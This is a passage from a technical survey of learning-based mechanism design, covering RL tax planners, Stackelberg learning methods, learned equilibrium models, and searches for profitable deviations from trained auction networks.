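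In phase one, the agents train without taxes for 25 or 50 million steps (the paper gives both figures). The utility penalty for labour starts small and grows. Each move takes 0.21 units of labour and each house takes 2.1. At the full penalty, a beginner who wanders for 100 steps and builds one house for 10 coins gains about 7.6 units of utility from the coins and loses 23.1 to labour. It would have done better by standing still, and an agent that learns this early may never discover that building can be worthwhile.

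In phase two, the planner starts to set taxes, and the planner and agents learn together for another billion steps. An untrained planner sets rates at random, and an agent that faces a rate near 100% has no reason to improve. So the planner's maximum rate starts at 10% and rises to 100% over the first 27 million steps (54 million samples in the 2020 paper).

The planner's entropy bonus also follows a schedule, starting high and falling over 50 million steps, so the planner's early taxes are close to random within the cap. The agents can see the current rates, so this gives them practice under many tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise.

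This practice helps the designer avoid the mistake in the subsidy example. If the agent sees the subsidy before it acts and has already learned how to respond to both 0.9 and 1.1, the designer can compare the two without retraining the agent, and will correctly conclude that it should pay more.

Part of the agent's response is still missing, because how hard it works now can depend on the taxes it expects in later periods. It learns to predict those taxes from experience, so its predictions adjust only as it keeps training.

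The agents also learn faster than the planner. After every 6,000 steps of simulation, the agents' network takes 40 update steps, while the planner's takes four and uses a learning rate a third as large. This is a two-timescale scheme in practice, though without a proof.

A billion steps allow about 167,000 such rounds. Training the agents from scratch before each round, at 25 million steps each time, would have taken about four trillion steps.

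### What the AI Economist achieved

The 2021 paper first tested the method where economists already know the answer. In its one-step economy, 100 agents with different skills each choose how many hours to work, and their choices don't affect each other's. The economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula in 2001 for the best marginal tax rate in this kind of economy:

$$T'(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)} .$$

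Here z is income, and G(z) is the weight that society gives to people who earn more than z. The factor a(z) compares how much income there is around z with how many people earn more. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra coin. With G = 0.4, a = 2 and e = 0.5, the best rate is 37.5%. If people responded more strongly, with e = 3, the best rate would be 9%.

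The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, and the difference in welfare wasn't statistically significant over five runs. A free market and the US federal schedule both did much worse. So simultaneous learning can find a designer's optimum, at least when the agents don't interact and each makes only one decision.

In the dynamic economy, the AI Economist beat the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity in the 2020 paper. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower. In the 2021 paper, the advantage over the formula was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On a second welfare measure, which gives more weight to the poor, it was 8% and 2%, respectively.

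The formula was probably a stronger baseline in the 2021 paper than in the 2020 one. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity by regression, using the incomes agents earned under different tax rates. In 2021, they tried many values and kept the one that gave the highest welfare. With four agents, that value was about 3, while regression gave about 0.87.

The gap between these numbers comes largely from trade. When the tax on high incomes rises, the best builder buys fewer materials. Prices and sales then fall, so the agents who collect wood and stone earn less, even though the higher rate doesn't apply to them. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income.

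The agents also learned to avoid taxes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that. An agent who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. If it earns all 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 60. The most skilled agents learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes under the AI Economist's schedule and the Saez schedule, which both tax some high incomes at lower rates than middle ones. They did not do this under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner trains against agents who avoid taxes, so the welfare gains already account for this avoidance.

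These results show that the learned taxes beat several alternatives, and the 2020 paper followed up with a test on human players. Nobody knows the optimum for this economy, so the results can't show whether the planner found it. A reward curve that has levelled off can't show this either. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms "can converge to suboptimal policies without diagnostic indication".

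### Giving the agents time to adjust

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies how long the agents have before the designer moves again. The workers and the planner all run on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model's weights stay fixed, and both sides learn from records of past choices and results in their prompts. Each of 100 workers chooses its weekly hours, and the planner revises the tax rates once per tax year.

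| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years (approx.) | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

After a tax change, the workers' utility kept shifting for up to 120 steps. With tax years of 8 or 16 steps, the planner therefore judged each schedule by workers who had barely begun to respond to it. The number of revisions doesn't explain the differences between runs, since the run with the fewest tax years tied for the best result. But the workers in the short-year runs had far fewer steps in total, so their lack of experience may explain part of the gap.

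The planner's prompt first encourages it to explore and later to settle on what has worked, much like the AI Economist's entropy schedule. In another comparison, the planner reached 84.9% of optimal welfare with both instructions, 77.9% without the instruction to explore, and 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

Even with long tax years, the planner stopped short of the optimum, a schedule that no change could improve. In a test with the seven US brackets, its schedule gave 93% more welfare than current US rates. Karten and colleagues then tried a grid of changes to that schedule, and the best one gave 114% more.

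With several designers, there is no single optimum to aim for. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments that each have their own households and compete for capital. A government whose capital tax is above average loses capital to the others. If capital moves freely, a government with a 20% rate loses 5% of its capital per year when the average is 15%.

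Their algorithm keeps each government's policy fixed for several steps while the households act at every step. It also phases in the competition. Capital can hardly move at first and becomes fully mobile after 1,000 episodes, when the governments and households have had time to adapt to each other.

With two governments, average output was 4.1% higher under the new method than under independent PPO, in which every learner treats the others as part of its environment. The Gini coefficient of income, a measure of inequality, was 5.0% lower, and household consumption was 4.8% lower. Two other baselines came within 1% of the new method's output.

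With five governments, the new method had the least inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods, but also the lowest output, 7.6% below the best. This gap in output lowers the governments' objective by only about half a percent in the reported units, because they maximise the logarithm of output times equality.

However, these totals don't show whether the governments reached an equilibrium. That would take a measurement of each government's deviation gain.

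### Where the learning settles

*Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) gives a condition under which a designer and an agent converge when they take turns updating their policies. In each round, the agent computes its best response to the designer's policy, and the designer then computes its best policy while treating the agent's as fixed. For each side, a constant limits how far its best response moves when the other side's policy moves by one unit. If the product of the two constants is below 1, there is exactly one equilibrium, and each round brings the policies closer to it. With a product of 0.5, eight rounds shrink the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of at least 256.

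The equilibrium need not be the designer's optimum, because the designer treats the agent's policy as fixed. In Garrido-Merchán's commitment example, the designer can earn 3.5 by playing its first action half the time. But against any fixed reply, the designer earns the most by always playing that action. When it does, the agent switches replies, and the designer earns 2.

The theorem's condition holds here if the agent's response is smooth. The designer's best choice never changes, so its constant is 0, which makes the product 0 too. The theorem then guarantees that the two sides settle on the worse outcome.

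He and colleagues applied their approach to electricity prices on a three-node grid. A utility sets tariffs to even out the share of income that households spend on electricity, and three aggregators manage solar panels and batteries for the households that own them. The aggregators update every three simulated hours and the utility every three days, so the utility updates only about 33 times in a 100-day run. Wholesale prices became steadier, and richer households ended up paying higher fixed charges. These results suggest that learning settled on a sensible tariff, but the utility might have done better by anticipating how the aggregators would respond.

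In some games, learning doesn't converge. One example is a game with two rooms and a discount factor of 0.8. In the first room, the designer can stay, which gives it a reward of 1, or move both players to the second room, which gives the agent a reward of 3. In the second room, the agent can stay, which gives it 1 and the designer 2, or go back, which gives neither player a reward.

If the agent always stays in the second room, the designer should move there, because moving is worth 8 and staying in the first room forever is worth 5. But if the designer always moves, the agent earns more by going back each time to collect another 3. If the agent always goes back, the designer earns nothing by moving, so it should stay in the first room. Then going back is worth nothing to the agent, so it should stay in the second room, and the designer should move again.

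Q-value iteration, which recomputes every Q-value from the current ones in each round, gets stuck in the same loop. Starting from zero, it soon enters a six-round cycle in which the designer chooses to move in two rounds and stay in four. A designer that could commit would avoid this cycle. If it moved with probability 0.625, the agent would be just willing to stay in the second room, and the designer would expect about 7.7.

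Jeong and Lee (2026) warn of such cycles in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, which covers games where the two sides' interests only partly conflict. They prove that after k rounds the error in the Q-values is at most

$$\frac{6\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}+\frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

ε is the most that either player could lose, at any round or at the equilibrium, if the other switched to a different action. The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second doesn't. In the paper's test game, γ is 0.8 and ε has to be at least 0.5, so the second term is at least 7.5, three times the designer's equilibrium value of 2.5.

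The errors in the runs shrank steadily, far below the bound. But the game has only one state, so every action leads to the same future. After the first round, the ranking of the actions depends only on their rewards, so the policies couldn't have cycled.

Zero-sum games are easier because the agent's best response minimises the designer's payoff. A designer that learns slowly can therefore hold that response fixed and still follow the true gradient, as RegretNet does with bidders' misreports.

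Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use such a game in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* to find errors in models that predict which of two answers people prefer. One language model, the leader, answers a prompt. Another, the follower, sees the answer and writes an alternative. The follower tries to make several preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader tries to prevent this. Where the models disagree, their predictions are more likely to be wrong, so these pairs of answers are good candidates for human labels.

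SMIDA updates both players in every round, but the leader learns more slowly. A regulariser keeps each player close to a reference policy. The follower sees the leader's answer before it replies, so it learns a separate reply to each answer, and the best replies stay the same when the leader's policy changes. If the follower's step size times its regularisation strength is 0.1, the gap to its best reply, measured in log-probabilities, shrinks by 10% per round, or a hundredfold in 44 rounds. The leader's best policy does change during learning, because it depends on the follower's replies.

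Formenti and colleagues prove that both players' policies converge to the game's unique equilibrium, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The result applies to the final policies, called the last iterate, and holds when the policies can be stored in a table and both players have a regulariser.

The experiments used a neural version of the algorithm, which the proof doesn't cover, to train language models. On new prompts, the trained models found more pairs on which the preference models disagreed strongly and got the preference wrong. A synthetic oracle, standing in for people, determined the correct preferences.

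## Can the agents' responses be learned once and reused?

A designer can learn in advance how agents respond to a wide range of choices, then look up the response to its current choice. This avoids both the lag of simultaneous learning and the need to retrain the agents at every update. ReMBo's replay buffer also reuses old data, but its value networks still need more training whenever the mechanism changes.

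### Training one agent for every designer

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) train a single agent to respond to any designer policy. Each training episode uses a new, randomly chosen policy, and the agent's observations include a short description of that policy, called the context. Gerstgrasser and Parkes then freeze the agent and train the designer. When the designer's policy changes, only the context changes.

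The context consists of the designer's answers to a fixed list of questions about what it would do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The designer is one player and commits to a policy. If it remembers only the agent's last move, the answers to three questions describe its policy completely: what it does in the first round, after the agent has cooperated, and after the agent has defected. An agent that gets the answers "cooperate, cooperate, defect" is facing tit-for-tat and should cooperate.

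On 12 two-player games of ten rounds each, this method came close to the best possible result after about 50,000 simulated steps, including the agent's own training. A designer whose agent relearned by Q-learning in every episode needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still far from the optimum after 2 million. The reported results for an earlier method, based on evolutionary search, come from a run of 1.28 billion steps, but that method may have reached its final score much sooner, so a tenfold or greater reduction in steps is the safer estimate.

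These games are small enough for random training to cover the policy space. The players remember both moves of the last round, which gives five situations with two actions each, so there are only 32 deterministic policies. In a larger problem, the designer can move to policies that the agent never encountered in training.

In the subsidy example, a real agent accepts any subsidy x of at least 1, and the designer keeps 3 − x. Suppose the designer considers 300 subsidies, from 0.00 to 2.99, and the learned agent responds correctly to all but one: it accepts 0.40, which a real agent would refuse. The designer then predicts a payoff of 2.60 at 0.40 and chooses it over the true optimum of 2, but earns nothing when the real agent refuses. If the learned agent had instead wrongly refused a subsidy of 2.00, the designer's choice would not have changed. Searching for the highest predicted payoff therefore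 selects errors that overstate the designer's payoff, even if the model is right 99.7% of the time.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes test after training whether the agent is best-responding. They freeze the finished designer and train the agent for another 50 iterations against that designer alone. If the agent's reward rises, it wasn't best-responding before. The agent improved only in the experiments built to show failures. The test takes just one short training run per finished designer, but it detects errors without preventing them.

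### Making the questions part of the designer's training

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that learning can fail if the designer's algorithm sees only the games and not the questions that precede them, though this setup would be simpler. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the designer loses nothing when both players cooperate. When the agent defects, the designer loses 2 if the designer cooperates and 3 if it defects too. Tit-for-tat is the best policy because the threat of punishment keeps the agent cooperating.

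But under tit-for-tat the agent never defects, so the designer never sees the threat's effect. It sees defections only under other policies, where the agent defects whatever happens and punishing earns the designer less than forgiving. Q-learning and basic policy-gradient methods therefore learn to forgive, and the agent then defects all the time. Evolutionary search avoids this problem because it scores whole policies rather than individual moves.

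The remedy is to make each question a step in the designer's own episode. Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, develop this into a general construction. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision maker sees only part of the state. Each episode has two phases:

- In the response phase, the agents' learning algorithm presents situations to the designer, and the designer answers with actions. It earns no reward.
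- In the reward phase, the agents' policies stay fixed while the designer plays the game and collects its reward.

The agents' learning is now a hidden part of the designer's environment, so the designer faces a single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer's answer "I would defect after a defection" comes before a game of cooperation, and reinforcement learning credits the answer with the reward from that game.

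A small game shows how much this credit matters. The designer plays action 1 with probability p. The agent queries the designer's policy once and copies the sampled action it receives. The designer gains 2 if the agent plays 1 and loses 1 if the designer itself plays 1, so its expected payoff is 2p − p = p, and it should always play 1. A learning rule that credits only the reward phase includes only the loss from playing 1, which gives a slope of −1. Crediting the answer to the query as well adds +2, for a total slope of 1. The −1 is the direct effect and the +2 is the effect through the agent, as in the hypergradient. Over 25 runs that started at p = 0.5, the average final p was 0.989 with full credit and 0.011 without credit for the answers.

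Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the POMDP is also the designer's best commitment against the given response algorithm. The proof requires the algorithm to start afresh in every episode and to learn about the designer only through the designer's answers. The designer must also act the same way in the same situation in both phases, so it must not be able to tell which phase it is in.

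When the researchers broke this last condition in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, the designer learned to give answers that made the agent cooperate and then to defect in the real game. It earned 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for an honest designer. In a coordination game, the designer reached its preferred outcome in all 25 runs when only the final game counted, but in only 5 of 25 when it earned rewards while the agent was still learning.

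The theorem doesn't require the agents to reach an equilibrium. If they respond badly, the designer's policy is optimal against that bad response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes can call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium only if the algorithm finds the agents' true best responses. Neither theorem guarantees that a particular learning algorithm will find the optimal policy.

### What the construction achieved, and what it cost

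In one application, the designer wants to sell an item to whichever of two buyers values it more. The designer can visit the buyers in any order and make each a single offer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let each buyer send one of two messages first. The first buyer's value is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, and the second's is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Without messages, the best possible welfare is 0.380. In all 25 runs, the learned mechanism reached 0.440, the highest welfare any allocation can achieve.

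With three to six possible values per buyer, the mechanism also beat the best mechanism without messages, by 0.034 to 0.056 on average, using the best checkpoint of each run. The buyers learned until none could gain more than 0.05 by switching to a fixed message, a tolerance about as large as the improvement. This tolerance matters less in the first example, where an exact equilibrium reaches 0.440.

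The second application is an online platform with two sellers who set prices by Q-learning. Such sellers can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. For each pair of prices, the platform decides whether to show both sellers, only the cheaper one, or neither. It doesn't know the sellers' costs, which are either 1.0 or 1.5. The learned rules gave consumers an average surplus of 0.697, 8.4% more than the best fixed price cap did. A simple rule that mostly showed the cheaper seller, within limits tuned on separate tests, gave a higher surplus, 0.736.

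This application shows that the construction doesn't shorten the agents' training. The platform tried 10,000 rules, and the sellers learned from scratch under each rule at both costs. Each of these 20,000 training runs lasted at least 100,000 rounds, for a total of at least 2 billion. The platform does have less work, since it can store its answers for the 120 different price pairs and make at most 120 decisions per episode.

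One of the best learned rules also shows how closely a designer can adapt to its simulated agents. At the low cost, it led the sellers to the same low price in all 25 fresh tests, whereas the simple rule did so in 20. The two rules differ only when the sellers' prices are unequal, which affects what the sellers experience while they explore. Sellers who learn differently might not respond the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave this question open, and warn that an optimised designer may exploit errors in the simulated agents. They recommend robustness tests, monitoring and retraining.

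The third application combines the construction with an agent trained in advance. Two players play separate games of Atari *Space Invaders* and can fire only if they have a bullet. The seller receives five bullets, one at a time, and can use each one or offer it for sale. A hit is worth ten times as much to the buyer as to the seller. The agent learns from screen images, so retraining it for each designer policy would take a great deal of computation.

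| Who commits first | Average price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.656 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
| Buyer | 0.235 | 1.17 | 2.43 |

Each designer trained for about 2 million steps over about 2,400 updates. Retraining the agent for 2 million steps at every update would have taken about 4.8 billion steps per designer. Instead, the agents trained once, in four stages of 2 million steps each, and 50 designers reused the result.

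Before training the designers, the researchers checked that the frozen agents responded sensibly. The buyer bought all five bullets at prices up to 0.5, and none at a price of 1. But each test used the same price for all five bullets, so the tests are weak evidence of how the buyer would respond to a designer that varies its prices. Giving an agent the context also doesn't ensure that it learns to use it. The first version of the seller didn't reliably adjust its prices to the buyer's offers, and the seller needed a special network to do so. The method covers only one agent at a time, because several agents would have to respond to each other as well as to the designer.

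### Networks that output an equilibrium

With several agents, the designer can train a network to predict their equilibrium directly. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) does this for games in which everyone moves once. The network takes a table of payoffs and outputs a probability for each combination of actions.

A game can have many equilibria, so the network learns to output the most random correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. It allows equilibria in which an agent can gain up to 0.01 by deviating. With this tolerance, the chosen equilibrium is differentiable with respect to the payoffs almost everywhere.

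A second network, the mechanism generator, reads a description of a design problem and outputs payments or taxes. These change the agents' payoffs, and the frozen equilibrium network predicts how the agents will behave. If θ denotes the generator's parameters, G the resulting payoffs, σ* the predicted equilibrium and L the designer's loss, the gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma^*}\,\frac{d\sigma^*}{dG}\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}.$$

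This is a hypergradient, and the equilibrium network supplies the factor dσ*/dG. The network was trained only to predict equilibria, so it wasn't obvious that its derivatives would be good enough to train on.

In the contract-design task, training the generator on 64 problems at each of 2 million steps requires 128 million equilibria and their derivatives. At a hundredth of a second each, an exact solver would take 15 days for the equilibria alone. The same equilibrium network also works for other design tasks, and a trained generator handles games from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 actions without further optimisation.

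Thoma and colleagues tried three tasks. In contract design, the designer can pay agents only for the outcome, because it can't see what they did, like a father who sees whether the Christmas tree is up but not which child helped. In machine scheduling, taxes should spread jobs so that the busiest machine finishes sooner. In the inverse problem, the generator must produce a game with a given equilibrium. They evaluated each solution with the equilibrium network and then with an exact solver:

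| Task | Equilibrium | Result according to the network | Result according to the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain in the designer's payoff (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 |
| Inverse problem: distance from the target (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
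| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The exact result is worse than the network's prediction in all six rows. If the network's errors were unrelated to the designer's interests, some exact results should have been better than predicted, so this looks very much like the problem in the subsidy example. For contracts under correlated equilibria, the exact gain is only a fifth of the predicted gain. The network predicts that 79% of the contracts do no harm to the designer, but the exact solver finds that this is true of only 52%.

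Thoma and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may be exploiting the network's inaccuracies. They suggest continuing to train the equilibrium network on the games that the generator produces, but leave this to future work. A designer can also use the exact solver at the end. A local search starting from the generated contracts raised the exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29, but it used 400 evaluations per problem, which offsets part of the saving.

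### Learned models of a population

All these methods need a simulator of the agents, or at least a description of their rewards. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, consider a designer who has neither and can only watch how a population reacts. Each agent has a fixed trait, such as a skill or preference, that the designer can't see.

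Zhang and colleagues' method, SWM-AP, learns a model that predicts the next state and total welfare from the current state, the designer's mechanism and the agents' estimated traits. One network estimates the traits from complete records of past interactions. The designer has only a partial record during a new interaction, so a second network learns to make the same estimates from that. The designer then trains with PPO, partly on simulated interactions, so it needs fewer real ones. The researchers report higher rewards from fewer real interactions than standard reinforcement-learning methods in tax design, team coordination and choosing where to build a facility.

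The second network can output probabilities for the possible traits, so the designer can be cautious while it is unsure which traits the agents have. These probabilities do not measure whether the model's predictions hold under an untried mechanism, and the training objectives do not penalize moving to one. Real interactions can reveal the resulting errors, but only after the designer has used the mechanism.

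The theory behind the method also assumes that an agent with a given trait always responds to a given mechanism in the same way. The workers in the AI Economist broke this assumption when they learned to avoid tax, because their response to the same tax changed even though their skills stayed the same.

### Retraining the agents, but choosing the trials carefully

A designer can also keep the full inner loop and run it fewer times. Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, do this with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients. The designer tries a set of incentives, such as tolls, and simulated agents learn an equilibrium under them. The designer then uses a statistical model of its payoff to choose the next incentives, favouring those where the payoff is likely to be high or is still very uncertain. If 100 trials are enough, the agents retrain 100 times,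 compared with 10,000 in the rough count for HPGD.

Mguni and colleagues restrict the method to Markov potential games. In these games, a single function, called the potential, covers all agents. When one agent changes its policy, its return and the potential change by the same amount. Many games in which agents compete for a shared resource, such as road space, have this property. The designer can then influence any number of agents through one function. In one experiment the method set incentives for 2,000 agents, and in another it reduced congestion on part of London's road network.

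They also prove that the agents' equilibria change continuously with the incentives, so the search can find the best incentives. Having a potential isn't enough to guarantee this continuity, because every single-agent problem is a potential game, including the subsidy example, where the agent's best response jumps at a subsidy of 1. A designer who relies on the theorem therefore has to check its other conditions.

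Black-box search works best when the designer has few settings to choose, but the platform's display rule has more than 10⁵¹ possible versions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled 10,000 of them at random, using as many seller training runs as PPO. The best one gave a surplus of 0.464 in fresh tests, well below the 0.643 of a fixed price cap. Bayesian optimisation chooses its trials better than random search, but it would still have to model a payoff that depends on 120 separate decisions.

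However, Bayesian optimisation corrects many of its own errors. If the statistical model predicts too high a payoff for some incentives, the designer tries them, agents retrain under them, and the lower payoff is added to the model. The remaining errors come from the simulation. Mguni and colleagues assume that the designer knows what the agents want, or has a good approximation, and that real people behave roughly as an equilibrium predicts. If the simulated drivers care less about tolls than real ones do, every trial will have the same error.

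## How do we know that no profitable deviation was missed?

A search for deviations can reveal a flaw in a mechanism but can't rule one out, because it gives only a lower bound on what an agent can gain by deviating. If the search finds a policy that earns an agent 0.5 more than complying, the agent's best deviation gains at least 0.5. If the search finds nothing, the agent may have no profitable deviation, or the search may have stopped too early or got stuck. As Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, the regret that a numerical search reports for an auction lies between zero and the true regret.

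A weak search for profitable deviations makes a mechanism look better than it is. Training makes this worse, as with ReMBo's value networks, because the loss never penalises a deviation that the search doesn't find.

In games that unfold over time, a deviation that looks profitable may not be. If a designer tries 100 deviations in the same simulated episodes and keeps the best, some of its apparent gain is luck, so the designer should replay that deviation in fresh episodes. The designer also has to measure the gain by playing the deviation, because an estimate that comes only from a value network, as in ReMBo's larger games, can be too high or too low.

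### What the auction searches missed

You et al. measured how much the usual searches miss in four auction networks: RegretNet, ALGnet, and two later designs called RegretFormer and CITransNet. All four were originally tested with the method from RegretNet's final tests, a gradient search from random false bids, but with very different settings. RegretNet's search uses 1,000 starting bids and 2,000 steps, RegretFormer's uses one starting bid and 1,000 steps, and ALGnet's uses 300 starting bids and 300 steps, with steps 100 times smaller than the other two.

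You et al. then swapped settings among three of the networks. The table gives deviation gains, in thousandths, for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1.

| Search settings | Gain found in RegretFormer | Gain found in ALGnet | Gain found in RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretFormer's | 5.17 | 3.89 | 1.55 |
| ALGnet's | 144.02 | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| RegretNet's | 10.59 | 4.78 | 1.62 |

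The gain found from deviating under RegretFormer is 28 times larger with ALGnet's search settings than with RegretFormer's own. But ALGnet's settings find the smallest gains for the other two networks, so no search in the table is strongest for all three. Small steps can follow a narrow ridge that large steps jump across, but they take longer to cover the same distance.

ALGnet's results show that stopping the search early can miss most of the gain from deviating. With 300 starting bids, the search found a gain of 0.14 thousandths after 100 steps and 4.67 thousandths, 33 times as much, after 2,000. ALGnet's default of 300 steps found a third of the 2,000-step gain. If utility changes by at most one unit per unit of bid, 100 steps of size 0.001 can move a bid by only 0.1.

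With five bidders and ten items, a 3-hour check of ALGnet found a regret (the gain from deviating) of 0.15 thousandths, and a 217-hour check found 5.24 thousandths. A 15-hour check with 300 starting bids and 500 steps found 4.81 thousandths, so most of the extra time added little.

### Testing one item at a time

A designer can catch some of these failures with little computation. You et al. try 1,000 evenly spaced bids on one item while the bidder stays honest about the others, record the largest gain, and repeat this for every item. The largest gain over all items is a lower bound on the true deviation gain, because the bidder could choose to lie about only one item. With ten items, this takes 10,000 trials per bidder, whereas trying every combination of bids would take 10³⁰.

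For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound was 2.17 thousandths. ALGnet's own search had found only 1.56 thousandths, so it had missed a more profitable lie about just one item.

The lower bound can be far below the true gain when lies work only in combination. If a bidder gains 1 by underbidding on two items together and nothing by underbidding on either alone, the bound is 0. Adding up the gains from lying about each item separately also gives 0 here, and in other cases it overstates the gain, because two lies that each work alone may not work together.

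You and colleagues therefore use the single-item results only as starting points. Their guided search starts from the best lie for each item, and from all those lies combined, then follows the gradient as before. For ten items, that makes 11 starting points instead of 1,000. With five bidders, the search found a gain of 5.25 thousandths in 1.19 hours, slightly more than the 217-hour check found. With five bidders and two items, it found 0.38 in nine minutes, while trying every combination of bids took 86 hours and found 0.39.

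For three bidders and ten items, the guided search confirmed the gain from lying that had been reported for RegretNet, but found a gain twenty times the reported one for CITransNet in an auction of the same size. RegretFormer's gain rose to 365.80 thousandths, 71 times the original figure, so even the earlier 28-fold correction had missed more than half of it. RegretFormer had seemed to earn much more revenue than RegretNet, 6.18 against 5.54, but those figures assume honest bids, and bidders who found these lies would not pay the same amounts.

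RegretFormer also needed 240 extra random starting points, with settings that You and colleagues chose for that network. The guided search is much better, but its result is still only a lower bound.

### How to run a better check

Exhaustive search should come first where the game is small enough, because it can check the solver meant for larger games as well as the mechanism. In a finite game with known probabilities, once the other agents' policies are fixed, sweeping through the deviator's states and actions gives its best deviation exactly. A designer can run the solver on a small game, such as the repeated Chicken for which Guresti and colleagues computed exact gains, and see whether it finds the known answer.

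In larger games, the designer can freeze the finished mechanism and train new agents against it from scratch. An agent that learned alongside the mechanism may have given up on an action early, when the action was still unprofitable, and never tried it again. Gerstgrasser and Parkes's test continues training the existing agent instead, which takes less computation but can leave the agent stuck at a poor reply.

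Training one agent from scratch isn't enough to rule out a profitable deviation. If each training run has a 30% chance of finding the best deviation, five independent runs all miss it 17% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 3% of the time. Runs of the same algorithm can all miss the same deviation for the same reason, though, so the designer should also vary the algorithm and step size and test some deviations written by hand, such as "always take the fast lane".

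Finally, a paper should report its search budget (the number of starting points, steps and random seeds, and the computing time) and how the measured gain grew as the budget rose. ALGnet's gain flattened out after about 1,000 steps, which is reassuring but shows only that this search had finished. A search from a single starting bid can get stuck at a poor local maximum, however many steps it takes.

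Kong and colleagues examine a trained CITransNet to find internal features that raise or lower revenue, welfare and bidders' utility. This can help explain why an auction behaves as it does, but they still have to search for profitable lies to learn how a feature affects bidders' incentive to lie.

### Proving that no deviation exists

All these checks give lower bounds. To rule out a profitable deviation, the designer needs an upper bound, and the theory of Markov decision processes provides one. Suppose a function V̄ satisfies

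$$\bar V(s)\;\ge\; r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar V(s')\bigr]\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a_i,$$

where r_i is the deviator's reward and s′ is the next state when everyone else complies. Then no deviation starting in s can earn more than V̄(s), since at every step the reward plus the discounted remainder stays within the limit.

In the three-cell corridor from the first section, the designer might guess V̄ = 1 for the left and middle cells, and 0 once the agent has reached the right. From the middle, stepping right is worth at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and every other move is worth at most 0.9, so the guess passes. Any guess that passes gives a valid upper bound on the deviation gain, though a poor guess gives a loose one. If the designer had recommended always stepping left, which earns nothing, the bound would be 1, compared with a true gain of 0.976.

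The inequality must hold in every state, and sampling can't establish that. If a learned V̄ violates it by up to 0.01 in some states, the bound rises by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.99.

Researchers can check some trained auction networks completely. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) adapted tools for verifying neural networks to auctions like RegretNet's. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, use such tools to make honest bidding exactly optimal in single-item auctions. Their network only chooses the winner. Honest bidding is then optimal if a winner would still win with any higher bid, and if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

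To check whether the auction is honest, a solver searches for a bid that wins and a higher bid that loses, with the other bids unchanged. Each unit of the auction's neural network passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the solver can describe the network with linear equations and one on/off variable per unit. This lets it rule out whole regions of bids at once. If it proves that no such pair exists for any bidder, the auction is exactly honest. If it finds a pair, the designer can train on it or raise the winner's price to the point above which that bidder always wins.

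The method needs very small networks. The main experiments use networks with two layers of 20 units and cover up to five bidders. Verifying a RegretNet variant with layers of 50 units took between 21 and 100 minutes with five bidders. Verification can also remove a network's apparent advantage over a simpler auction. With five bidders, the verified RegretNet variant's revenue was on average 2.8% below an upper bound, compared with 2.4% for a second-price auction with a minimum price and 0.87% for the main method of Guo and colleagues.

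### What exact honesty costs

Another way to guarantee honesty is to restrict the mechanism so that no one can gain by lying. In one such design, a network gives each bidder a priority that rises with its own bid and never rises with anyone else's, and the bidder with the highest priority wins.

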